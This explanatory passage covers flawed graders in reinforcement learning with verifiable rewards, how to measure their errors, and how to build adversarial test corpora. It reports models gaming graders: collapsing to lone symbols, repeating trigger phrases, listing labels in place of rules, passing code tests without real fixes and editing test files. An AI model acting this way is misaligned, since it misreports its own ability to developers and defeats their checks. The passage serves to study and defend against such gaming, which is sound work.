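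| Model grader added to Math-Verify | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for grading to make R1-Distill-Verifier. Fine-tuning raised recall from 49% to 62% and precision from 68% to 73% on replies that Math-Verify rejected, so they expected the fine-tuned model to be the better reward.

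On DeepScaleR, the run looked normal for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply while the share of replies that GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply. The trained model had begun to answer with a lone "{" or a long string of random characters. The table understates the damage because it shows each run's best score. Even the best science score was below the 36.4 that Qwen2.5-7B scored before training.

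With xVerify-3B as the grader, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts throughout the run. The trained model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.9% to 21.7% and did not collapse late in the run.

The untrained DeepSeek grader is harder to explain. It accepted 23.6% of the single-symbol replies, yet the model trained with it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their model wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested another explanation. A model can only learn to repeat a reply that it already writes now and then, so the number of times a contentless reply earns a reward depends on two rates:

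rewarded replies per step = replies per step × share with that content × acceptance rate

With 256 replies per step, a string that makes up 4% of replies and passes half the time earns about five rewards, while one that makes up 0.3% and passes 90% of the time earns fewer than one.

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model with seven graders and used this product to predict which contentless reply it would adopt first. The prediction was right in all 12 main runs where the model adopted one, while the acceptance rate alone was right in only six. They also compared the two graders from Huang and colleagues' study. The model exploited R1-Distill-Verifier, which accepted "{" on 63% of problems, in all three runs. It exploited the untrained DeepSeek grader, which accepted "{" on 13%, in one run out of three.

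Lyu and colleagues had to plant the strings in the model's earlier training data, because the model wrote such replies only 19 times in 174,760 attempts on its own. Their results therefore show which weakness a model is likely to exploit first, but not how often models start doing so without planted examples.

### Tests on newer graders

Two studies repeated parts of these tests on more recent models. Li and colleagues gave Zhao and colleagues' ten replies to Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3-30B accepted at least one of the ten on 79 to 98% of questions, depending on the test set, and Llama 3.3 did so on 33 to 99%. These figures aren't comparable with the averages in the earlier table because they count a question if any of the ten replies passed. For example, a grader that accepted each reply on 20% of questions, independently of the others, would accept at least one on 89%.

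The newest graders with published results are two Qwen models from 2026. Lyu and colleagues tested them with 14 fixed replies on Huang and colleagues' 471 problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems (about seven) and "True" on 0.4%. It accepted none of the other replies. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially only "{", but often enough to meet the study's requirement that a grader accept some string about 10% of the time.

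In Zhao and colleagues' test, the older Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" on 88% of MATH problems. The much lower rate of 1.5% may be partly due to the prompt, and both of the 2026 models come from one developer. The 14 replies had fooled earlier graders, so a grader that rejects them may still accept others, as the "{" in the case of Qwen3.6 suggests. Neither study tested a current proprietary model.

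### Why vague answers fail where empty ones pass

Khatore and colleagues found that vague, long or multiple answers generally lowered model graders' scores. That seems to contradict the results for contentless replies, but the studies differ in several ways.

A vague answer still makes a claim that the grader can check against the reference and find inadequate. "Solution" makes no claim that could conflict with the reference, so the grader may supply the answer itself. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their strings were accepted much less often when they followed a wrong solution. The comparison is rough because they counted whether any string in a set passed in one test and averaged over strings in the other.

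The studies also measure success differently. Khatore and colleagues compared manipulated replies with plain ones from the same model. If a model's plain answers pass 60% of the time and "Solution" passes 40% of the time, the manipulation fails by this measure because it lowers the score. The grader is still badly flawed, because a reply without an answer should never pass.

The grader's instructions can matter more than either of these. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of contentless replies in Zhao and colleagues' test and 1.2% of the attacks in Huang and colleagues'. Different replies can't explain the whole gap, because both studies included a lone comma. The comma passed on 77.3% of MATH problems in the first test, while single symbols as a group passed on 0.4% of problems in the second. In their accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues gave general-purpose models a prompt that left out the question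 and told the grader to reject nonsense such as a random string. If they used the same prompt for the attacks, the low rate is consistent with the 2.8% that Zhao and colleagues found on MATH when they left out the question.

Results for fine-tuned graders also depend on the set-up. In Zhao and colleagues' test, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems, but in Li and colleagues' test it accepted none of the ten replies on any AIME problem. Zhao and colleagues used the grader's own prompt for step-by-step reasoning, while Li and colleagues describe reading the verdict from the first word of the output. A grader trained to reason first may behave very differently when it has to answer immediately.

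Grader size doesn't explain the disagreement. Khatore and colleagues used fairly small graders, including Qwen2.5-7B. In Zhao and colleagues' test, that model accepted far fewer contentless replies than Qwen2.5-72B, but in Huang and colleagues' test it accepted more, 3.7% compared with 1.2%. A developer can't infer a grader's robustness from its size without also knowing the prompt.

Khatore and colleagues kept their prompts fixed, but a model in training adapts to its grader. A reply that passes only occasionally at first can become the model's answer to nearly every question, as "Thought Process:" did.

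## What happens when a model is trained on a faulty grader

If 1 in 200 replies on a benchmark includes a phrase that the grader always accepts, the error can raise the score by at most half a percentage point. Training with the same grader rewards the phrase and makes it more common, so the error can spread to nearly every reply. Other errors only slow learning, even when they are far more common.

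### Random errors and the learning signal

An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the reply is correct. Let a be the false acceptance rate, r the false rejection rate, and t the true reward, 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. The formula for reported accuracy then also gives the expected reward of a single reply:

expected reward = a + (1 - a - r) × t

Many RLVR runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO takes a group of replies to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward to get that reply's advantage. Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

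Suppose a share c of the group is correct. The average expected reward is a + (1 - a - r) × c. Subtracting this from the expected reward of each kind of reply gives

correct reply: (1 - a - r) × (1 - c)

wrong reply: -(1 - a - r) × c

With a perfect grader, the advantages would be 1 - c and -c. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J = 1 - a - r (Youden's index). The separate a term cancels because it raises every reply's expected reward equally.

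In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implies for a whole training run. If J is positive, wrong replies gradually die out. If J is 0, the model drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong replies take over. In their idealised analysis, the size of a positive J affects how long the model takes to learn but not its final accuracy, which is the same as with a perfect grader. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial grading errors, accuracy switched from rising to falling as J dropped below 0.

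A negative J means that the grader accepts wrong replies at a higher rate than correct ones. A J near 0 arises more easily. For example, Cai and colleagues tested a model grader on 500 replies, and its error counts imply a J of at most 0.04, regardless of how many of those replies were correct.

### Two graders with the same J

A strict grader with a = 0.05 and r = 0.30 has the same J, 0.65, as a lenient grader with a = 0.30 and r = 0.05, so by the formula they should be equally good for training.

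However, GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad and colleagues show that the gap between the expected advantages of correct and wrong replies is then J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 - q)) and q is the share of replies that the grader accepts. The table gives this gap for three levels of accuracy.

| Share of replies that are correct | Perfect grader | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
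|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 1.69 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 1.31 | 1.69 |

The strict grader gives a stronger signal while most replies are wrong, as they are early in training on hard problems, but the lenient grader is better once most are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a matching result from the Python experiments. At a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most grading errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Scores this low mean that most replies were wrong. Both scores were also well below the error-free score, so when training time is limited, a delay in learning can leave the model with a lower final score.

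The formula also treats a and r as constant, although Rad and colleagues note that both rates can drift as the model changes. Suppose a grader never rejects a correct reply but accepts any reply that contains a certain word, and 1% of the model's wrong replies contain it. J is then 0.99, which looks excellent. If the model learns to use the word in every reply, the false acceptance rate rises to 100% and J falls to 0.

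### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A systematic grading error depends on what the reply contains, such as a word or a format, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect grader. The models had to work out sums such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers always knew the right answer. They trained each model for up to 500 steps, with four replies to each of 64 questions per step.

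The table shows accuracy on new problems after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts wrong replies at random, half the time | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct replies at random, half the time | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct replies with a displayed LaTeX formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
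| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random grading errors did limited damage to Qwen, even at a rate of 50%. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its correct replies, so random errors can hurt a model trained for a fixed number of steps.

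When the grader rewarded the word "Certainly", the models opened their replies with it and still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. Accuracy levelled off because the word alone was enough to get the reward. Once every reply in a group gets a reward of 1, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing more from that group.

With "python", the models wrote what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, the model gave -33.054 instead of 79.637. Training reinforced the word along with this whole way of answering, which produced poor arithmetic.

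To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They score the model's replies with the perfect grader and average the advantages of those that contain the trigger. A positive value means replies with the trigger are better than average. They use about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, each in its own OLMo training run. The table shows four of these phrases.

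| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of replies before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | -0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | -0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off. "Let me verify" did no lasting harm because the model learned to solve the problems without it. "Reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, had almost the same conditional advantage but was twice as common at the start, and the trained model ended up repeating the prompt over and over instead of answering.

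A less reliable trigger can be much less dangerous. When the word "python" got wrong replies accepted only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect grader. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure is calculated from the perfect grader's scores and doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A likelier reason is that a wrong reply with the word scored 0.5 on average, so once the model could solve more than half the problems, it scored higher without relying on the word. If the trigger always works, a reply with it gets full marks, and no reply without it can score higher.

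### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

Egashira and colleagues found that a grader with fewer errors at the start can do more harm. They compared a tolerance on both sides of the correct answer with one only above it or only below it. The one-sided tolerance accepts fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

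Even a grading tolerance of one part in 10,000 made accuracy level off in a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and larger tolerances made it collapse. Xin's audit found the smaller tolerance in a grader for mathematics. For an answer of 79.637, that grader accepts anything within about 0.008, so a model trained on it gets no extra reward for getting the last digits right.

The danger also depends on the model. This instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger had no effect on it. A tester who counted how many of its wrong answers the grader accepted would have found none, although the same flaw destroyed the other two models' arithmetic.

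False rejections can also change behaviour, but they usually do less damage. When the grader rejected every reply in English, it turned down nearly all correct replies at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can adapt like this only if there is another way to give a correct answer. If a grader rejects every reply to a class of questions, the model learns nothing from those questions.

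The main pattern held over three repetitions, with other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But these experiments used invented errors on a single arithmetic task, and real graders may have several flaws that interact.

### Models that list the labels instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a flaw that follows from how a checker defines success. Each problem describes several trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." The checker applies the rule to the listed trains and accepts it if the results match the given labels.

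The prompt asked for the underlying pattern, but some models just listed each train's label, writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound and so on. The checker accepted the list because the labels were right. GPT-5 sometimes wrote the list in a form that looked like a rule but named individual cars. Boxing an unevaluated sum is a similar shortcut, since the reply repeats material from the question and leaves the checker to evaluate it.

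Helff and colleagues changed the checker to rename the trains and cars before applying the rule. The rule "carries a red car" still works after the renaming, but a statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more.

They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with each checker, for about 500 steps. For the copy trained with the original checker, the reward kept rising after about step 250, but the score from the renaming checker levelled off. By the end, the two scores differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. The difference stayed near zero for the copy trained with the renaming checker.

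Renaming leaves properties such as colour unchanged, so a reply could still list the eastbound trains by describing each by its own combination of properties. Both checkers would accept that list, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal this loophole.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 problems. GPT-5 nano used the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest ones. GPT-5 mini never used it at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never used it, so the researchers conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR.

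That comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models they list as RLVR-trained never used the shortcut either. The third, Olmo 3.1, had the longest RLVR training and used the shortcut 13 times. The training experiment isolates the effect of the checker but covers only one benchmark and one small model.

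### Evidence that an imperfect grader is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of 16 programs, and redrew these errors each time a problem came up.

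The table shows the change in the best score on 90 validation problems, relative to error-free training. If the error rate is p, both a and r equal p, so J is 1 - 2p.

| Error rate | J | Change in best score, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | -0.6 | -2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | -0.4 | -2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | 0.4 | -2.1 | -3.7 to -0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | -8.3 | -13.7 to -3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | -30.1 | -48.1 to -12.2 |

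Even at a J of 0, the model's best score was higher than before training. Plesner and colleagues never reversed the quarter-point penalty for replies without a code block, so the model could still learn the format.

Reversing the results for a whole group is a fairly mild error. It flips every advantage in the group, but if this happens less than half the time, the advantages still have the right sign on average. Reversing the results of individual programs seemed to do more harm. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals, 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.900 without errors, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

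Plesner and colleagues also tested the two error settings from the strict and lenient grader example. The best scores were 0.900 with more false rejections and 0.905 with more false acceptances. These similar scores don't show that the two kinds of error are equally harmful, because the experiment again applied errors to whole groups, where swapping the two rates leaves the learning signal almost unchanged. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to prioritise precision, but Plesner and colleagues now say their results can't support any such preference.

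The reassuring results don't extend to errors a model can learn, because the errors in these experiments were redrawn each time and no phrase or format triggered them. Plesner and colleagues state that they did not test persistent blind spots. In two further runs, they replaced the tests with a language model as the grader. The best score with a 30-billion-parameter grader was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the grader's own scores rose. This resembles exploitation, but it is a single run and they didn't identify a trigger.

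### Weak tests that repeat their errors

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested persistent errors that occur naturally in a real grader. MBPP's few tests accept some wrong programs, and the same ones every time. Zhang trained one set of models with these tests and another with about a hundred extra tests per problem, using the same problems, settings and five random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct.

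The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the two sets of models performed almost equally on 292 new problems. The models trained on the extra tests were ahead by 0.20 points, and Zhang's upper bound for their lead was 0.75 points, half the limit of 1.5 set before the experiment. But training improved the models by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 would be roughly a third of the benefit.

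The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed during training. It averaged 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, and it didn't grow in a longer run of 800 steps either. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

A word such as "Certainly" works on every question, but a program that wrongly passes the tests for one problem usually fails those for another. This may explain why the models didn't learn a general trick. The weak tests also reward correct programs, so a model gains nothing by choosing a wrong program when it can write a correct one. However, in about 12% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training did favour such code in those groups.

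Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% contained mistakes. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or unusual conventions. Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, showed similar patterns, but the experiment doesn't rule out exploitation by larger models or in much longer runs.

### How the results fit together

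Gupta and Joshi argue in their survey of 58 studies that these findings conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it can't trigger either gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect, as in Zhang's experiment.

Researchers dispute how much wrong reference answers harm training. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another study, researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, and average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. These wrong references rewarded the model for repeating its mistakes, whereas the reversed rewards in the first study were unrelated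 to the model's mistakes.

The classification doesn't explain every result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also point to the training settings and the model's existing tendencies, which can matter as much as the grading errors.

An important limit on this evidence is that 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used a Qwen model. Experiments with these models can make a faulty grader look harmless. Random rewards, which have a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that Qwen had seen the problems before. It could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

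Some of the 44 studies also used other models, and Egashira and colleagues found the same plateaus and collapses with OLMo. But trained models in the survey rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare the direction of effects but not their size.

### Classifying errors as well as counting them

Judged by error rate alone, a grader with 20% random errors would rank below one that accepts every reply containing a rare phrase. That ranking is right for scoring a benchmark but may need to be reversed for training, so a tester also needs to record whether a model could learn to trigger or avoid each error.

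The table does this for several kinds of error. The last column is a prediction based on the experiments in this section and the study by Zhao and colleagues, and the effect will vary with the model.

| Grading error | What a model could learn | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Times out on random replies | nothing | slower learning |
| Rejects answers with a full stop inside the formula | to leave out the full stop | slower learning at first |
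| Accepts a different wrong program for each problem | no trick that works on every problem | inflated reward, perhaps a small loss |
| Accepts numbers within one part in 10,000 | to stop at an approximate answer | plateau |
| Accepts any list that contains the reference | to list many candidates | plateau or collapse |
| Accepts "Thought process:" as an answer | to write only that | collapse |

A tester can classify an error by checking whether the same feature of a reply earns credit on many questions, how reliably it does so, and how often the model already writes it. Sampling the model's replies helps estimate that frequency but can miss rare features. A phrase that occurs once in 10,000 replies will probably not appear in a sample of 1,000. But a training run with 256 replies per step for 500 steps produces 128,000 replies, so the phrase would appear about 13 times even if the model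 never became more likely to write it.

Testers therefore also need to try replies that the model hasn't written yet. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the grader before training, by feeding it many generated inputs to find ones it wrongly accepts. Sampling the model's own replies still helps testers decide what to repair first. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model, and the share that exploited each problem's weak tests closely predicted where false acceptances would occur in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false acceptances.

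## Building and running a corpus of adversarial replies

An adversarial reply corpus is a collection of replies written to trigger defects in a grader, each paired with the verdict it deserves. It can't cover every reply a model will write, but many grading errors come from a few simple defects, such as a keyword search that ignores negation or a checker that tests only an expression's value. A developer can write a reply for each defect and run the grader on the corpus after every change.

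### From the contract to a test case

The developer starts by writing the grading contract, because without one there are no correct verdicts to store. For the Game of 24, it could have four rules:

1. A reply must commit to one answer, either an expression or a claim that no solution exists.
2. An expression must use each of the puzzle's numbers exactly once, use only the four operations and equal exactly 24. It may end in "= 24".
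3. A claim that no solution exists is correct only if an exhaustive search found none.
4. The prompt asks for a last line that begins with "Answer:", but a reply without that line is still correct if a reader can tell which answer it gives.

The fourth rule is a choice. A stricter contract would make the line compulsory, and some of the expected verdicts would change.

Each case in the corpus needs the problem, the reply, the expected verdict and the defect it targets. Recording where the case came from also helps.

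| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Reply | It is not impossible to make 24 |
| Expected verdict | reject |
| Defect | keyword search ignores negation |
| Legitimate twin | It is impossible to make 24 |
| Source | written by hand |

The corpus must keep each reply's exact text, since Xin found that a single newline or full stop can change a verdict. Two people should independently decide the expected verdict for each reply. If they disagree, the contract probably has a gap, and it's better to fix it than to take a vote.

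The twin is a legitimate reply that differs from the misleading one as little as possible. Without twins, a grader could pass the whole corpus by rejecting everything. A blog post on mpt.solutions describes a 72-case test set for a model that grades student quizzes. Twelve cases are adversarial, such as pleas for sympathy and answers that repeat the marking criteria, and the correct verdict for all twelve is "incorrect". A grader that rejected everything would score 12 out of 12 on them, and only the other 60 cases could expose it. With twins, a developer can count a pair as passed only if both verdicts are right, so a grader that rejects everything or accepts everything scores 0.

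The developer runs all 72 cases whenever anything changes that could affect a verdict, including a library version, the grader's prompt or the grading model. A full run takes about 90 seconds. When the grader makes a new mistake on a real reply, the developer adds that reply to the corpus as case 73.

### Fourteen replies and three graders

The table below shows a small corpus for the two puzzles, with seven pairs, and the verdicts of three invented graders.

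The last-number grader looks up whether the puzzle has a solution. If it does, the grader accepts a reply whose last number is 24. If not, it accepts a reply that contains "impossible" or "no solution".

The first-expression grader evaluates the first piece of text it can parse as arithmetic, even a lone number, and accepts the reply if the value is 24.

The answer-field grader requires exactly one "Answer:" and reads only the text after it. That text must be either the label "no solution", which the grader checks against the search result, or an expression, with or without "= 24" at the end. The grader parses the expression with a restricted parser, checks the numbers and calculates the value with exact fractions.

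| Puzzle | Reply | Should be | Last number | First expression | Answer field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, 12 | Answer: (12-4-4)\*6 | accepted | rejects (error) | accepts | accepts |
| 4, 4, 6, 12 | Answer: | rejected | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 4, 4, 6, 12 | Take 12, subtract both fours and multiply by 6 to make 24 | accepted | accepts | rejects (error) | rejects (error) |
| 4, 4, 6, 12 | Take all four numbers and combine them to make 24 | rejected | accepts (error) | accepts (error) | rejects |
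| 4, 4, 6, 12 | Answer: 12\*4-4\*6 = 24 | accepted | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 4, 4, 6, 12 | Answer: 12\*6-4\*12 = 24 | rejected | accepts (error) | accepts (error) | rejects |
| 4, 4, 6, 12 | (12-4-4)\*6, not (12-4)\*6, makes 24 | accepted | accepts | accepts | rejects (error) |
| 4, 4, 6, 12 | (12-4-4)\*6, or (12-4)\*6, makes 24 | rejected | accepts (error) | accepts (error) | rejects |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | This is impossible, so I suggest no expression | accepted | accepts | rejects (error) | rejects (error) |
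| 1, 1, 1, 1 | This is impossible, so I suggest (1+1+1+1)\*6 | rejected | accepts (error) | accepts (error) | rejects |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | It is impossible to make 24 | accepted | accepts | accepts | rejects (error) |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | It is not impossible to make 24 | rejected | accepts (error) | accepts (error) | rejects |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Answer: no solution | accepted | accepts | rejects (error) | accepts |
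| 4, 4, 6, 12 | Answer: no solution | rejected | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The last pair uses the same reply for both puzzles, because only the puzzle determines whether the claim is true.

| Grader | Legitimate replies accepted | Misleading replies rejected | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| First expression | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Answer field | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
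| Rejects everything | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The first-expression grader correctly accepts "It is impossible to make 24", but only because it finds the number 24 in the sentence. It has no rule for impossible puzzles. The twin reply with "not" shows this, since the grader accepts it for the same reason.

The answer-field grader accepts none of the misleading replies but rejects four legitimate ones: the solution written in words, the solution that rules out another expression, and two plain statements that the puzzle is impossible. All four lack an "Answer:" line. How much this matters depends on how often the model leaves out the line. If it rarely does, the developer may prefer to improve the prompt.

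Suppose the developer changes the grader instead. If a reply to an unsolvable puzzle has no "Answer:" line, the new rule accepts it when it contains "impossible" and no arithmetic signs. The grader now correctly accepts both plain statements of impossibility, but it also accepts "It is not impossible to make 24", which it used to reject. The number of correct verdicts still rises from 10 to 11, so a developer who looked only at the total would miss the new error. The test program should therefore list every verdict that changed.

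### Published test sets

Makers of software for grading students have kept suites like this for years. STACK's *Answer test results* documents a system that marks mathematics online. Its index lists 38 kinds of comparison, including separate ones for factored form and lowest terms, so a teacher chooses a contract by choosing a comparison. The developers generate the pages from the software's own unit tests, which are small checks that programmers run after changing code. These rows come from a 2024 copy of the STACK suite:

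| Student's answer | Teacher's answer | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|
| abs(x) | sqrt(x^2) | 1 |
| x | sqrt(x^2) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (a^b)^c, assuming a > 0 | a^(b\*c) | 1 |
| (a^b)^c | a^(b\*c) | 0 |
| 1/0 | 1 | -1 |
| {-sqrt(2)/sqrt(3)} | {-2/sqrt(6)} | -3 |

Most of these rows form close pairs. The rule for powers holds if a is positive but can fail otherwise. For example, with a = -1, b = 2 and c = ½, the left side is 1 and the right side is -1.

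A mark of -1 means that the comparison couldn't run. A mark of -3 means a known failure, such as the last row, where the two sets are equal but the software rejects the answer. The separate code lets the developers track an unrepaired defect without mistaking it for a new one. STACK's *String* has similar pairs for text, where "hello" matches "hello" but "Hello" and "heloo" don't.

STACK's cases are short formulas and strings because students type their answers into a box, whereas test sets for graders of language models contain whole replies. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong reply. The questions are split equally between four types of answer: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and text. At least two people labelled each reply, and another person settled disagreements.

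A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 replies but isn't balanced. Only 291 of them are correct, so a grader that rejected everything would be right 70.9% of the time.

| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 50.00% | 70.90% |
| Math-Verify | 66.95% | 76.00% |
| GPT-4o | 93.15% | 72.60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.35% | 62.40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85% | 87.90% |

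Math-Verify scores higher than GPT-4o on the harder set, but both are within about 5 points of a grader that does nothing useful. On the more informative balanced set, Math-Verify scores 85.6% on numbers but only 51.6% on text, barely better than rejecting every reply.

Another test set, also called *VerifyBench* (2025), has 3,989 questions from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Its replies average 4,553 tokens, so it tests whether a grader can follow a long solution. VerifierBench, from Liu and colleagues, adds a third label, "invalid", for abnormal replies such as those that break off or repeat themselves. The test set in *From Accuracy to Robustness* has 8,000 replies to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labeled the replies.

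These sets are useful for comparing graders on ordinary replies. A limited search found no published set with paired cases for hedged answers or claims of impossibility, so a developer who needs them will probably have to write them.

### Where new cases come from

Writing cases by hand is the quickest way to start. The mpt.solutions post covers six kinds of attack with two handwritten cases each, and estimates that writing them takes an afternoon. But people write the attacks they already know about, and the post warns that students would try others.

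Automatic rewriting produces far more cases. The rewrites in Xin's audit keep or change an answer's meaning in a known way, but a program can also damage a correct solution at random. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes Questioner, which grades programming exercises by comparing a student's program with the teacher's on many inputs. To set the number of inputs, Questioner makes wrong programs by applying 37 kinds of small change to the teacher's solution, then keeps testing until the results distinguish them from the original.

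Some of these changes leave the answer correct. In the Game of 24, for example, swapping the two fours in (12-4-4)\*6 gives the same expression, so an independent solver should check every rewritten expression before it is added to the corpus as a wrong answer.

Rewriting also depends on the answers a developer starts with. Only 0.1% of the real reference answers Xin collected were sets or intervals, too few to test those forms, so Xin added synthetic ones.

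Another method is to run several graders on the same replies and have people examine the disagreements. To build VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues collected about 1.45 million replies, had five language models judge them, and kept those on which the models split three to two. People labelled 2,000 of these, and 1,000 remained after the researchers removed unsuitable ones.

This method finds difficult replies efficiently, but it can't find errors that all the graders share. If all five models accepted the same empty phrase, it would never reach a human annotator. The selection also lowers the scores of the five models, which include Qwen2.5-72B, so it would be unfair to compare them with graders that played no part in it. If only two or three of them are right about each reply, their average accuracy can't exceed 60%. Their published scores average 60.6%, so at least a few verdicts must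 have changed since the selection.

Logs of real evaluations contain replies that no tester would have thought of. In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language model to search its logs of AI agents for signs of cheating, and people checked each successful case. On a benchmark of 498 software repairs, OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed other cases.

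Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Failed attempts also belong in a corpus, because a later change could make them succeed. For instance, some models edited the test files, but this had no effect because the scoring system restored the files before grading. If a developer removed that step, rerunning a stored attempt would reveal the mistake at once.

Before adding a logged reply to the corpus, a tester can keep shortening it while the grader still makes the same error. The cause is easier to see in the short version, which is also easier to pair with a twin. The tester should keep the original too, since the error may depend on the reply's length.

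### Searching for flaws with an AI agent

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (May 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues presented BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing the tasks. They tried it on ten benchmarks for AI agents, in areas such as software repair and web browsing.

BenchJack first maps how a benchmark produces a score and where the agent's output enters that process. It then searches the code for eight classes of flaw that the researchers compiled from earlier incidents. Finally, it builds an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official program, using only information and actions available to a model under test. If the attack earns a high score without solving any tasks, that proves the flaw is real.

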